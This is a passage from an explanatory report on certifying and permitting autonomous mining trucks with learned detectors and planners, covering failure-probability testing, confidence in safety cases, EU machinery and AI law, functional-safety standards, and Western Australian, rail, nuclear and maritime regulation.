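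But this argument doesn't show how bad the software is in the remaining 1% of cases. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a single realistic test can expose a fault like the one in the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which was certain to destroy the mission. The argument doesn't work for a learned detector, and it covers only software, so the mine still needs reliability figures for the radios and brakes.

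According to Bishop and colleagues, the software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station originally had a target failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that the eventual target of 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the simpler hardware backup. Statistical tests later supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

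### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers reject all these calculations because software doesn't wear out. A program either contains a fault or does not, so they see no sense in giving it a failure rate. The formula for failure-free tests requires the chance of success to be the same on every run. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, accept that each run of a program succeeds or fails, but deny that this condition is usually met.

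One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because its counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours before failing on the next leap day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that any copy will run for two hours.

Daniels and Tudor prefer civil aviation's approach, which is disciplined development under the software standard DO-178C, and would add mathematical proof wherever practicable. They report that no passenger jet has been lost because software developed to this standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents that involved software, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the requirements themselves were unsafe.

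The usual reply is that a fault may always cause failure in the same situations, but those situations occur unpredictably, as with the detector that always misses a dusty pickup at dusk. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, say that the leap-day example describes a badly planned test, since testers should sample all the dates on which the program will run. They also observe that citing 30 years of safe flying is itself a statistical argument, and a vague one. Making it properly would require showing that most aircraft systems really met their targets, and that they did so because of the standard. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the examples don't meet the statistical model's conditions.

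*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives one set of sufficient conditions. The program must start each run from the same internal state, inputs must arrive with the same frequencies in tests as in use, and testers must recognise every failure. The program may make random choices if each outcome has a fixed frequency, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

Littlewood and Strigini think the model is reasonable for nuclear protection systems because demands may come a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next. Daniels and Tudor allow a similar exception for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs. At the mine, demands on any one truck come about 20 years apart, but the stop's software is not that simple, because a detector that tracks moving vehicles has to store recent images, and its memory may slowly fill up or become corrupted.

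The objection therefore helps in planning the tests. If the crew restarts the software every morning but working trucks run for weeks, a fault that builds up over several days will not appear in the tests. The crew should stage some demands on trucks that have just finished a long run. It should also spread the tests over a full year, because 150 consecutive working days could miss the winter. With these precautions, a bound of 1 in 1,000 seems meaningful. A supplier who offers only a large total of trouble-free hours has not answered the objection.

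### Numbers, judgement and independent challenge

Even people who accept failure probabilities disagree about putting a number on confidence. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue for doing so in *Confidence* (2007). Advocates say that without a number, nobody can tell how much the remaining doubt adds to the risk. Bishop and colleagues point out that at Sizewell B it was never clear how confident the regulator was in the figure of 1 in 1,000, or how confident it needed to be. Members of a study group set up after the plant was licensed suggested a new principle, that companies should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety claims. Words alone can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood a "fair chance" of success differently.

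Defenders of structured judgement answer that numbers give a false sense of precision and can lead people to dismiss justified concerns. Before the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small. Two NASA researchers later examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in safety cases and found that all could produce implausible results. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

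Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. If a case has 19 sub-claims at 99% confidence and one at 10%, the average is still almost 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by calculating confidence only after reviewers have checked the logic of the case and tried to refute it. Reviewers would reject a sub-claim at 10%, so the case would never reach the calculation. They might accept a sub-claim at 80%, so the review offers less protection there, though the calculation may then draw attention to the weakness.

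Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic still needs care. In one example, tests give 95% confidence in a claim and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the methods are independent, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from the tests alone, although the analysis found nothing wrong. Using the tests' 95% for the case where the methods are not independent would give about 99%, which seems more sensible if the tests are adequate by themselves.

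Advocates of independent challenge want people outside the project to look for mistakes. British nuclear safety principles call for a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, and for an independent assessment of the test programme. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with outside experts to find defeaters, and they suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute a claim. An outsider may notice that the mine's trucks have a remote-control mode, which no formula would reveal. The mine should arrange this outside review before anyone calculates confidence, because an assessor cannot put a sensible number on a doubt that nobody has thought of.

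### How well people judge safety cases

All these approaches depend on the quality of people's judgement. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases and found a gap between the published methods for assessing confidence and what practitioners need. Bloomfield and Rushby report scepticism among the interviewees that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". Such interviews show what practitioners trust, but not how often they are right or whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

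The disagreement at Sizewell B suggests that experts can differ over the same evidence even in a mature industry. Bishop and colleagues say that people find it hard to express their beliefs as probabilities and are particularly poor at judging extreme ones. This is a problem for their own formula, in which an assessor who is 99% sure of a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 must use about 0.01, while one who is 99.91% sure can use 0.001. Few people could say which of these confidence levels they hold, so the backup's measured performance is a better basis for a decision than a claim of 99.91% confidence.

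Companies can measure how well their reviewers find errors by planting some. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial with 48 errors planted in the requirements and designs of car software. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48 errors. One of the tools, made by Tudor's company, also found an error that nobody had planted and worked much faster. The mine could run the same test on a copy of its safety case. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted flaws, they probably miss about a fifth of real flaws that are equally hard to spot.

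### Safety cases for AI systems

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of modern AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may also have no agreed correct answer to test it against, in which case they argue that it is no worse than the person or system it replaces. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for such arguments and connect them to continuing tests and monitoring. They illustrate the approach with a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from an autonomous haul truck.

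Recent cases for AI models also include claims that depend on a chain of steps. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a 2025 example in which a developer claims that it will take a dangerous function out of service within a week. Three things must go right, starting with detecting every new kind of cyberattack within a day. If the three are independent and the developer is 90% confident of each, its confidence in the whole claim is only 73%. Adding steps that must all go right lowers confidence, unlike adding independent evidence for a single claim.

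The mine's protective stop avoids most of the difficulties that Lee and colleagues describe. It has one narrow task, the crew knows exactly where it parked the pickup, and the mine can keep using the same software version. A planner built on a general-purpose model is harder to assess, because an outside company may update the model without notice. The mine's records of 200 conflicts a year would then cover a mixture of versions. Unless the supplier agrees to freeze the model, the mine cannot claim that the planner gives way in 99 conflicts out of 100, and it must get the missing protection from traffic separation or the protective stop.

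## Certifying the machine under product law and safety standards

To sell the truck in the European Union, a supplier must show that it meets the legal health and safety requirements for machinery, even if the mine's own engineers are satisfied with the safety case. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation sets these requirements. A 2006 directive covers machines placed on the market before that date, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must design the machine to meet the requirements, prepare technical documentation, carry out the relevant conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA.

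The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) covers haul trucks, but Article 2 of the consolidated text excludes trains (though not machinery mounted on them) and seagoing ships, including the machinery on board. A mine that builds autonomous trucks for its own use counts as their manufacturer. A company that converts existing trucks may also have to carry out a new assessment if the conversion adds a hazard that the original maker didn't plan for and the truck needs significant new protection.

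### Classifying the safety function

The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The protective stop clearly fits. The planner is harder to classify because its main purpose is hauling ore, but meeting the mine's target also depends on the planner giving way.

Under IEC 61508, engineers cannot assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours unless they treat it as safety-related. The mine's planner is allowed two such failures a year in 240,000 truck-hours, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is slightly below the 10⁻⁵ limit. The supplier must therefore either develop the planner as a safety-related system or assume 2.4 failures a year. The higher failure rate would raise each driver's risk by a fifth and put it above the mine's target.

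A planner that could drive a truck into a pickup is almost certainly a safety component under the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, even if its supplier describes it as software for saving fuel and time. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not count AI as a safety component if it is used only to improve performance or convenience, but does count any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

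### Choosing the standards

The Machinery Regulation doesn't require manufacturers to follow standards. If they follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, manufacturers have to demonstrate compliance in some other way in the technical file. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, reported in August 2026 that the regulation still had no harmonised standards on AI (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for a law firm, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science as well if they want to avoid liability.

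The first standard to consider is IEC 61508, which for software relies mainly on development methods that become more demanding as the SIL rises. One of its tables marks the use of AI to correct faults during operation as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Readers sometimes misread this entry as a ban on AI, but it concerns software that recovers from its own faults, which is a different task from detecting a pickup. A supplier may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if it explains why and the assessor agrees.

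Two provisions of the standard could help a supplier certify a learned detector. An optional annex explains how to judge existing software from failure-free tests. It uses the same kind of calculation as the mine's staged demands, and the test inputs must likewise be representative. A supplier can also argue that a component is "proven in use" if the component has a narrow, clearly specified function and records from similar conditions show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the SIL. This will be hard to argue for a detector, because a new pit has different dust and vehicles, and retraining effectively produces a new component.

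The current edition dates from 2010, before today's neural networks became common in machines, and the IEC has been working on a third edition for several years. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, says AI development differs so much from the methods in conventional safety standards that suppliers will need "alternative safety arguments". It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

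### AI inside a safety function and AI under supervision

The technical report on AI and functional safety that ISO/IEC published in 2024, TR 5469, helps a supplier decide how much of this applies. It sorts AI by its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the mine |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | The detector in the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Software that looks for signs of worn brakes |
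| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers write the braking software |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The planner |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Software that predicts when to order tyres |

If the stop used only conventional ranging and braking, engineers could develop it under IEC 61508 in the usual way, whatever kind of AI drove the truck. The learned planner would be at level C, since ISO/IEC's example for that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the detector is part of the stop, the AI moves to level A1 and the supplier has to justify the detector itself.

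The planner is an imperfect fit for level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction but is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. At the mine, collisions increase as the planner fails more often, so an assessor could reasonably ask for some of the evidence expected at level A1.

A second scale sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I AI can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. For Class II, these standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the AI the properties it needs. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A learned detector with a narrow task would probably be in Class II. ISO/IEC proposes choosing the required properties and their acceptance criteria at each of three stages, from creating the model to running it.

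A technical report contains advice and no requirements, so a supplier cannot be certified as conforming to TR 5469. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. Part 3, a collection of worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Even a finished technical specification would not automatically become a harmonised standard in the EU.

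Autonomous mining trucks also have their own standard, ISO 17757. Its 2019 edition covers the truck and the systems around it, including positioning, perception, communications and the supervisory system. It requires a risk assessment and relies on other standards for the reliability of safety-related controls. A supplier that follows it should have worked out what a truck does when its radio link fails, but the standard has no method of its own for deciding whether a trained detector detects pickup trucks reliably enough.

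### When a third party must assess the machine

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that always need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Four are mechanical products such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover products that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into machines. For a built-in system, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. A truck maker that buys a safety component already assessed by a notified body does not need to have the truck reassessed just because it contains that component.

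The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and specialists disagree about whether it includes a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. This matters because most learned components in machines are frozen this way. Wolny and colleagues, who include staff from two German federal agencies, say the term covers only systems that continue to learn in use. Intertek (2025) argues that it also covers frozen networks, because the risk comes from behaviour acquired through training, regardless of when the training took place. Intertek sells assessments of this kind and would benefit from the broader reading.

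The introduction to the original law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), partly supports each side. It exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector cannot learn on the truck, so it meets the first condition, but it hardly meets the second because nobody programmed the rules by which it recognises a pickup. The introduction also justifies outside assessment partly by the systems' opacity and dependence on data, and freezing a network changes neither. Still, the narrower reading seems more natural, because "self-evolving" would be a strange description of software that stays the same until someone replaces it.

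There is also a practical reason to treat continuous learning more strictly. ISO/IEC warns that if a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

The dispute may make little difference to the mine's supplier at first. Wolny and colleagues point out that a second list in the regulation includes devices for detecting people and logic units for safety functions. Products on this list may also need a notified body if no harmonised standard covers them. Until such a standard exists for learned detection, the supplier will probably need an outside assessor under either reading. After that, a supplier that follows the standard could assess a frozen detector itself under the narrow reading, but not under Intertek's.

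The Commission can also move products between the lists. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs on the stricter list if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. As the standards and methods improve, the case for keeping learned components on that list will weaken.

Official guidance has not settled the question. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by the compliance software vendor IBF Solutions, reported on 11 November 2026 that the Commission had released four chapters of its guide, on topics such as cybersecurity and vibration. The guide's editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions and were still working on autonomous mobile machines. The finished guide will not be legally binding, so before designing the test programme, a supplier should ask its notified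 body which interpretation it uses.

### How the AI Omnibus changed the rules

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product and the product's own law requires third-party assessment. A learned protective stop could therefore have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to machinery, including the one that defines high-risk AI.

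The Commission must now write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* adds four more of the Act's articles, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new rules should apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

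Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a two-year gap in which machinery has no equivalent legal rules for AI. Its example is a forklift's emergency brake that fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. It argues that a voluntary standard cannot replace a legal duty.

Moving machinery out of the AI Act is only one cause of the gap. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to the same date in 2028, so they would not have protected the forklift driver any sooner. The Machinery Regulation has its own requirements for control systems from January 2027, which include recording data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keeping machines with self-evolving behaviour within their defined task and space. The more serious concern may be what the Commission writes in the new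 rules, since EUROGIP says the effect will depend on their precise content and on how they are adapted to machines.

### Submitting the evidence

When a notified body is involved, the supplier can choose to have it examine the design and a sample truck, audit the company's whole quality system, or check every truck individually. For a learned detector, examining the design seems better than auditing the quality system if the notified body also looks at the staged demands, because a well-run company can still train a detector that misses dusty pickups.

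For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data, and how the company developed and tested it. The regulation sets no maximum failure probability. The standards and the AI Act differ in how much use they make of one:

| Document | Does it accept a measured failure probability for a learned component? | Does it require evidence of process? |
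|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | It can support the technical file, but the law sets no figure | Yes |
| AI Act's high-risk requirements, due in machinery law by August 2028 | Developers must declare accuracy, but the law sets no general minimum | Yes |
| IEC 61508 | Only as support, through an optional annex and the proven-in-use route | Yes, more at higher SILs |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | It discusses statistical evaluation but sets no requirement | It gives advice only |
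| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Unsettled while in draft | Unsettled while in draft |
| ISO 17757 | It has no rule of its own | Yes, through risk assessment |

A supplier that submits only a measured miss rate will therefore probably also have to explain where the training images came from, who checked the labels, and how it controls changes to the software. A file with only those records would also be inadequate for the mine, because it couldn't support the claim that the stop fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000.

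A safety case can combine the two kinds of evidence, but the assessor may have little experience with safety cases. Wolny and colleagues say that they are rare in machinery, although standards for autonomous cars treat them as central. Researchers have not agreed on how to structure the argument for a learned component, and following published guidance does not guarantee that a notified body will accept the result. Agreeing the main claims with the assessor before staging thousands of approaches would reduce the chance of having to repeat them.

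### Learned components at higher integrity levels

Some engineers would bar learned components from the higher SILs because IEC 61508 requires its strictest development methods there, and most of those methods assume a written specification. More testing helps only up to a point. At 20 staged approaches a day, it would take about six years to demonstrate even the highest failure probability that SIL 4 allows for a rarely needed function, and the supplier would probably have replaced the software by then. For a function in constant use, demonstrating SIL 2 would take the mine's fleet more than 12 years of operation without a dangerous failure.

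People who would admit learned components on evidence reply that banning the technology ignores how well a particular detector works. The mine can test a bound of 1 in 1,000 in a few months, and that bound already lies at the border of SIL 2 and SIL 3. A ban can also leave workers with less protection. Wolny and colleagues note that manufacturers already sell some AI monitoring as an "assistance function", citing Altendorf's hand guard for circular saws. Because safety doesn't officially depend on an assistance function, its maker may never have to show how often it fails, although users may come to depend on it.

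A fixed ban at SIL 3 seems too blunt, but the evidence still limits how reliable a supplier can claim a learned detector is. If the mine needed a stop that failed on only 1 demand in 100,000, it could reasonably combine a learned detector that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 with a conventional device that fails on 1 in 100. The supplier would then have to show that dust and other shared causes rarely make both fail together.

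### Reading a certificate

A supplier may show the mine a certificate marked "SIL 2" for its detection system. The certificate might cover the camera's electronics, the operating system or the company's development process, but not the trained network.

A certificate would support the mine's claim only if it named the protective stop as the function and detection software 4.2 as the version, gave the demand rate and operating conditions, and specified whether the failure probability includes the network's errors. If the assessor considered only hardware faults, the mine still has to establish the detector's miss rate from staged demands. If the certificate is for version 4.1, the mine needs the assessor's written confirmation that it also covers 4.2.

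## Obtaining permission to operate on a site

Even if a truck is certified, a particular mine may not be allowed to run it without a driver. The assessor examined the truck as the supplier built it, but the risk also depends on the mine's roads, radio network, dust and traffic. A separate regulator for the workplace, railway or waterway therefore usually oversees the company that operates the machine.

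Suppose the invented mine is in Western Australia, where mines have long used driverless trucks. The state's main guidance on them is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that the department drafted with mine operators and manufacturers.

### The current law in Western Australia

The law behind the code has changed since 2015. The department issued the code under the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, but new work health and safety laws replaced the safety parts of that legislation on 31 March 2022, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Minerals safety*. The code remains in effect because, under the arrangements in WorkSafe WA's *Work health and safety and transitional codes of practice*, codes approved under the 1994 Act are treated as if the minister had approved them under the Work Health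 and Safety Act 2020. The change is easy to miss because the regulator, WorkSafe WA, still described the code in terms of the old Act on its web page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* in February 2025.

In August 2026 Western Australia's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety published *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code for all vehicles on mine roads. It has only a short section on autonomous machines and refers readers to the 2015 code for details, so a mine with driverless trucks needs both. The two codes differ on how an operator shows that it is ready. The 2015 code describes a project management plan that needs the regulator's approval, whereas the traffic code refers to a notification of high-risk mining activity.

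One such notification, on a list of forms from the Government of Western Australia, is for introducing or substantially changing mobile "externally-controlled plant", which is probably the category for autonomous trucks. Under the general rule in the same government's *Notification of high risk mining activity* (2022), the operator cannot start until the regulator has acknowledged the notice and a waiting period has passed, and must then do the work as the notice describes.

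The regulator's acknowledgement of a notice is weaker than approval of a safety case, so the mine should not treat it as a judgement that the trucks are safe. The notice still limits what the mine can do. If it describes four trucks working by day, the mine would need to notify the regulator again before running 40 at night.

Neither code is law in itself. A court may use a code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard, and an operator may choose another method if it is at least as safe.

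### Equivalent safety, even without communications

Under the 2015 code, an autonomous mine should achieve "equivalent or better safety performance" compared with what people could reasonably expect from a manned one, even if the trucks lose contact with their control system. The standard is a comparison with human drivers, and the code sets no maximum failure probability.

A probability can still support the comparison. In the earlier example of a mine replacing its manned trucks, each light-vehicle driver started with a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of dying in a collision with a truck. The mine's target for driverless trucks is the same, so meeting it would give these drivers equivalent safety with no margin. The code does not specify whether safety must be equivalent for each group of workers, but the mine should assume that it must.

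The condition about lost communications is stricter than a limit on average risk, because the code calls for equivalent safety even during an outage. Suppose the radio network is down 1% of the time, and traffic separation, which relies on it, fails in 1 encounter out of 100 during outages instead of the usual 1 in 1,000. Over a whole year, the separation failure rate rises by only 9%, but during an outage every driver on the road is at ten times the usual risk.

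The mine could have each truck stop when it loses the link, provided that the truck detects the loss quickly. A truck that waits three seconds before treating the link as lost travels another 33 m at 40 km/h, so it needs 75 m to stop on level ground instead of 42 m. The code's definition of a safe state also allows a truck to keep operating, as long as a hazardous event is unlikely.

Under the code, the risk assessment should determine how critical each safety function is and how well it must perform, and machines should shut down safely if part of the system fails. The code refers to IEC 61508 and other standards for the details of functional safety, but it has no specific provisions for learned components. It lists ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous earth-moving machines, as still under development, and an operator who follows only the code would miss a decade of later work.

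### Separation and stopping distance

The 2015 code prioritises separating vehicles over relying on sensors. It recommends keeping autonomous trucks apart from manned vehicles where possible and considering separate roads for light vehicles. The traffic code also requires the gap between vehicles to exceed the measured stopping distance of the worst-braking vehicle, fully laden, at its maximum speed, with bald tyres, on a slippery descent. On the mine's wet 10% descent, this means a gap of more than 129 m at 40 km/h.

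The traffic code also has a formula for the distance at which a driver must be able to see a hazard. With *G* in place of the code's symbol for gradient, it is:

$$\text{SSD}=\frac{(R_t+B_t)V}{3.6}+\frac{V^2}{254(d+0.01G)}$$

*V* is the speed in km/h, *Rₜ* and *Bₜ* are the driver's reaction time and the brakes' delay in seconds, and *G* is the gradient in per cent, negative for a descent. The friction factor *d* should come from tests on the site. Without them, the code suggests 0.47 for a good, dry road.

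That default would be dangerous at the invented mine. With a total delay of one second, the formula gives a stopping distance of 28 m for a truck at 40 km/h on a dry 10% descent, but the mine's truck needs 71 m. A factor of 0.47 implies braking at 4.6 m/s² on level ground, and the loaded truck can brake at only 2 m/s². The mine should use distances measured with its own loaded trucks.

### Dividing duties with the supplier

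The Department of Mines and Petroleum divides responsibility between "system builders", who design, supply and install the system, and "system operators", who use it. Builders should set the performance specifications, explain how to maintain and test the system, and tell the operator about residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. Operators should first assess the site, then include the builder's information in their own safety plan and train everyone who works near the trucks.

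Operators should also audit any equipment they provide themselves, such as radios, servers and positioning systems. For example, a supplier may assume that position reports arrive within half a second. If the mine's network takes three seconds, a pickup travelling at 40 km/h will be up to 28 m further along the road than the truck's software allows for.

Information about residual risk is only useful if the operator can act on it. For example, a shift supervisor can act on a warning to keep trucks below 35 km/h on wet 10% descents, but can do little with a warning that performance "may be reduced in adverse weather".

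A contract between the two companies cannot neatly divide their legal duties, because under Western Australian law several people can hold the same duty at once. Under the traffic code, a mine that modifies a machine also takes on the designer's and manufacturer's duties for the modification. If the mine makes the protective stop less sensitive to dust so that trucks stop less often, it is probably responsible for that design choice.

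### From a closed test area to the whole fleet

The 2015 code advises operators to "start simple and small and gradually build up capacity". Commissioning begins in an isolated area, with documented tests of the safety systems, of performance and of how the parts work together. Each result should be traceable to a version of the system, and the companies need a formal way to deal with unresolved defects before the operator accepts the trucks. The code leaves the pass marks to the companies. The invented mine might use these, all of them illustrative:

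| Stage | Entry criteria | Exit criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal and site risk assessment | The mine has described the routes, tasks, traffic and software version | The mine has consulted its workers; every hazard has a control and a named owner |
| 2. Closed test area | The regulator has acknowledged the notice and the waiting period is over; barriers keep everyone else out | 4,093 staged demands on the stop and 408 staged conflicts, with no failures; every truck stops safely after losing its radio link |
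| 3. Hauling with a safety driver | No safety defects remain from stage 2; light vehicles stay off the route | Three months of work by day and night; engineers can explain every intervention |
| 4. Four trucks with nobody aboard, in mixed traffic | Light-vehicle drivers have trained; gates and remote stops work; independent reviewers have no open objections | One year with no missed demand and at most ten conflicts in 20,000 encounters |
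| 5. All 40 trucks, added in steps | The notice covers the larger fleet; the mine has reassessed traffic at the new density | None, because monitoring continues for as long as the trucks run |

Stage 4 uses four trucks to limit the damage if a claim is wrong. With a tenth of the encounters, the mine would still expect only 0.002 collisions a year even if the planner failed to give way in 1 conflict out of 10, which is ten times its allowance.

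But a small fleet also produces little evidence. Four trucks would meet about 20 conflicts a year, and the mine needs 408 without a failure to show, with 98.3% confidence, that the planner gives way in at least 99 out of 100. Waiting for that many would take about 20 years, so the crew has to stage these conflicts too, which would take about four weeks at 20 a day. Even a planner that fails in only 1 conflict out of 200, half the allowed rate, would have an 87% chance of failing at least once in 408. The mine should therefore decide before it starts how many failures it will tolerate and how many more conflicts it will then stage.

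The limit of ten conflicts in stage 4 tests traffic separation. If separation failed in 1 encounter out of 1,000, the expected number of conflicts would be 20, and the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be about 1%.

A safety driver may be hurt in a collision or a rollover, so the 2015 code lists people riding on an operating autonomous truck among the scenarios to assess. A careful driver also brakes before the protective stop can act, so three months without an incident may be weak evidence that the stop works. Engineers need to replay the sensor data from each intervention and check whether the stop would have acted in time.

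The mine also needs criteria for going back a stage. One missed demand, or an unauthorised person inside the autonomous area, should be enough to suspend driverless running until engineers find the cause. Managers should agree on these criteria before stage 4, because agreement will be much harder once the mine's output depends on the trucks.

Independent review is optional under the 2015 code, in which a site's validation "may include independent auditing". The invented mine requires it for stage 4, when people in pickups first share the road with trucks with nobody aboard.

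### Changes and incidents during the release

Road layouts change throughout a release, and the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety attributes many mining incidents to changes in traffic management. On an autonomous site, each change has to be made both on the ground and in the trucks' digital map. One scenario in the 2015 code is a "virtual intersection" in the map that has not been built on the road. Operators should approve changes to the system before making them, record who made them, and retest the system afterwards.

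The 2015 code also advises that an incident is reportable if a truck moves without a command, leaves its area or fails to stop when told to, but not if it fails to start. The code cites sections of the 1994 Act, so operators need to check this advice against their current duties.

A near miss is only "potentially reportable", but it may be the most important event of the year for the mine's safety claim, because the stop may have failed on a demand. The mine should investigate every near miss, whether or not it has to tell the regulator.

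### Accreditation for driverless trains

The 2015 code does not apply to trains. Companies that run ore trains in Australia need accreditation from the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator under the Rail Safety National Law. An applicant must show it has the competence and capacity to manage the risks of its railway, and its safety management system must reduce those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The law sets no maximum failure probability. A company may use probabilities in its risk assessment, but the regulator accredits the company rather than the train, so the company's staff, procedures and control of changes matter more than any single probability.

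Rio Tinto's driverless trains in the Pilbara went through stages much like the mine's. In 2017 the trains ran in autonomous mode with drivers aboard, and one completed a pilot run of nearly 100 km with nobody aboard. The regulator approved driverless operation in May 2018, and a train made the first driverless ore delivery in July. A driverless ore train was involved in a collision in 2024 despite the accreditation.

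Where a haul road crosses a railway, the mine also needs approval from the railway's owner, according to the traffic code.

### Nuclear practice on software

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives numbers a larger role. Nuclear operators assign failure probabilities to their protection systems, and ONR's principles call for two "legs" of evidence when a system depends on software. One is production excellence, meaning good development practice and thorough testing by the supplier. The other is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the supplier's team examine the finished product, and which can include statistical testing.

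A stricter reliability target requires many more tests. For the protection software at Sizewell B, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free tests at the eventual target failure probability of 1 in 1,000, but would have taken about 46,000 at the original target of 1 in 10,000. Passing every test would still not make up for poor development, because the tests might repeat a mistake in the software's specification.

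It is less clear how a learned component would fare. ONR's *The impact of AI/ML on nuclear regulation* (2021), a study to advise the regulator, concluded that the safety principles were strong but that the guidance would need interpretation and additional reasoning. It described learned systems as opaque and warned that even robust testing may miss defects between test cases. It mostly considered systems that stop learning before use, because continuous learning adds to the burden of proof.

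The study also covers conservative Bayesian inference and safety monitors. It recommends that ONR develop a framework for regulating AI and help the industry build expertise. An operator cannot cite these recommendations as permission to put a learned detector in a reactor's protection system.

### Rules for autonomous ships

Ships have the least settled rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory code into effect in 2032. In late 2026, permission therefore still depends mainly on the country where the ship is registered and the countries whose waters it enters. Existing conventions continue to apply, including the collision regulations, which require every vessel to keep a proper lookout.

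The IMO sets goals and lets the shipowner show how the ship meets them. The owner describes the planned operation, the conditions in which the ship can operate autonomously, and the state it falls back to when those conditions are not met. A human master remains responsible for the ship but may be ashore. Under interim IMO guidelines from 2019, trials should be at least as safe as existing rules require, a standard similar to the Western Australian test of equivalence.

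| Regime | What the operator must show | Role of a failure probability | What is usually decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australian mines | Safety at least equal to a manned mine, even without communications | It can support the case; the codes set no figure | Control of site risks and changes |
| Australian railways | Competence and capacity to manage the railway's risks | It can support the risk assessment; the law sets no figure | The company's safety management system |
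| British nuclear plants | Sound development and independent checks | Operators claim one for each protection system | Agreement between both legs of evidence |
| Autonomous ships | Safety equivalent to existing rules within stated conditions | It can support the case; there is no general figure | Acceptance by the ship's flag state |

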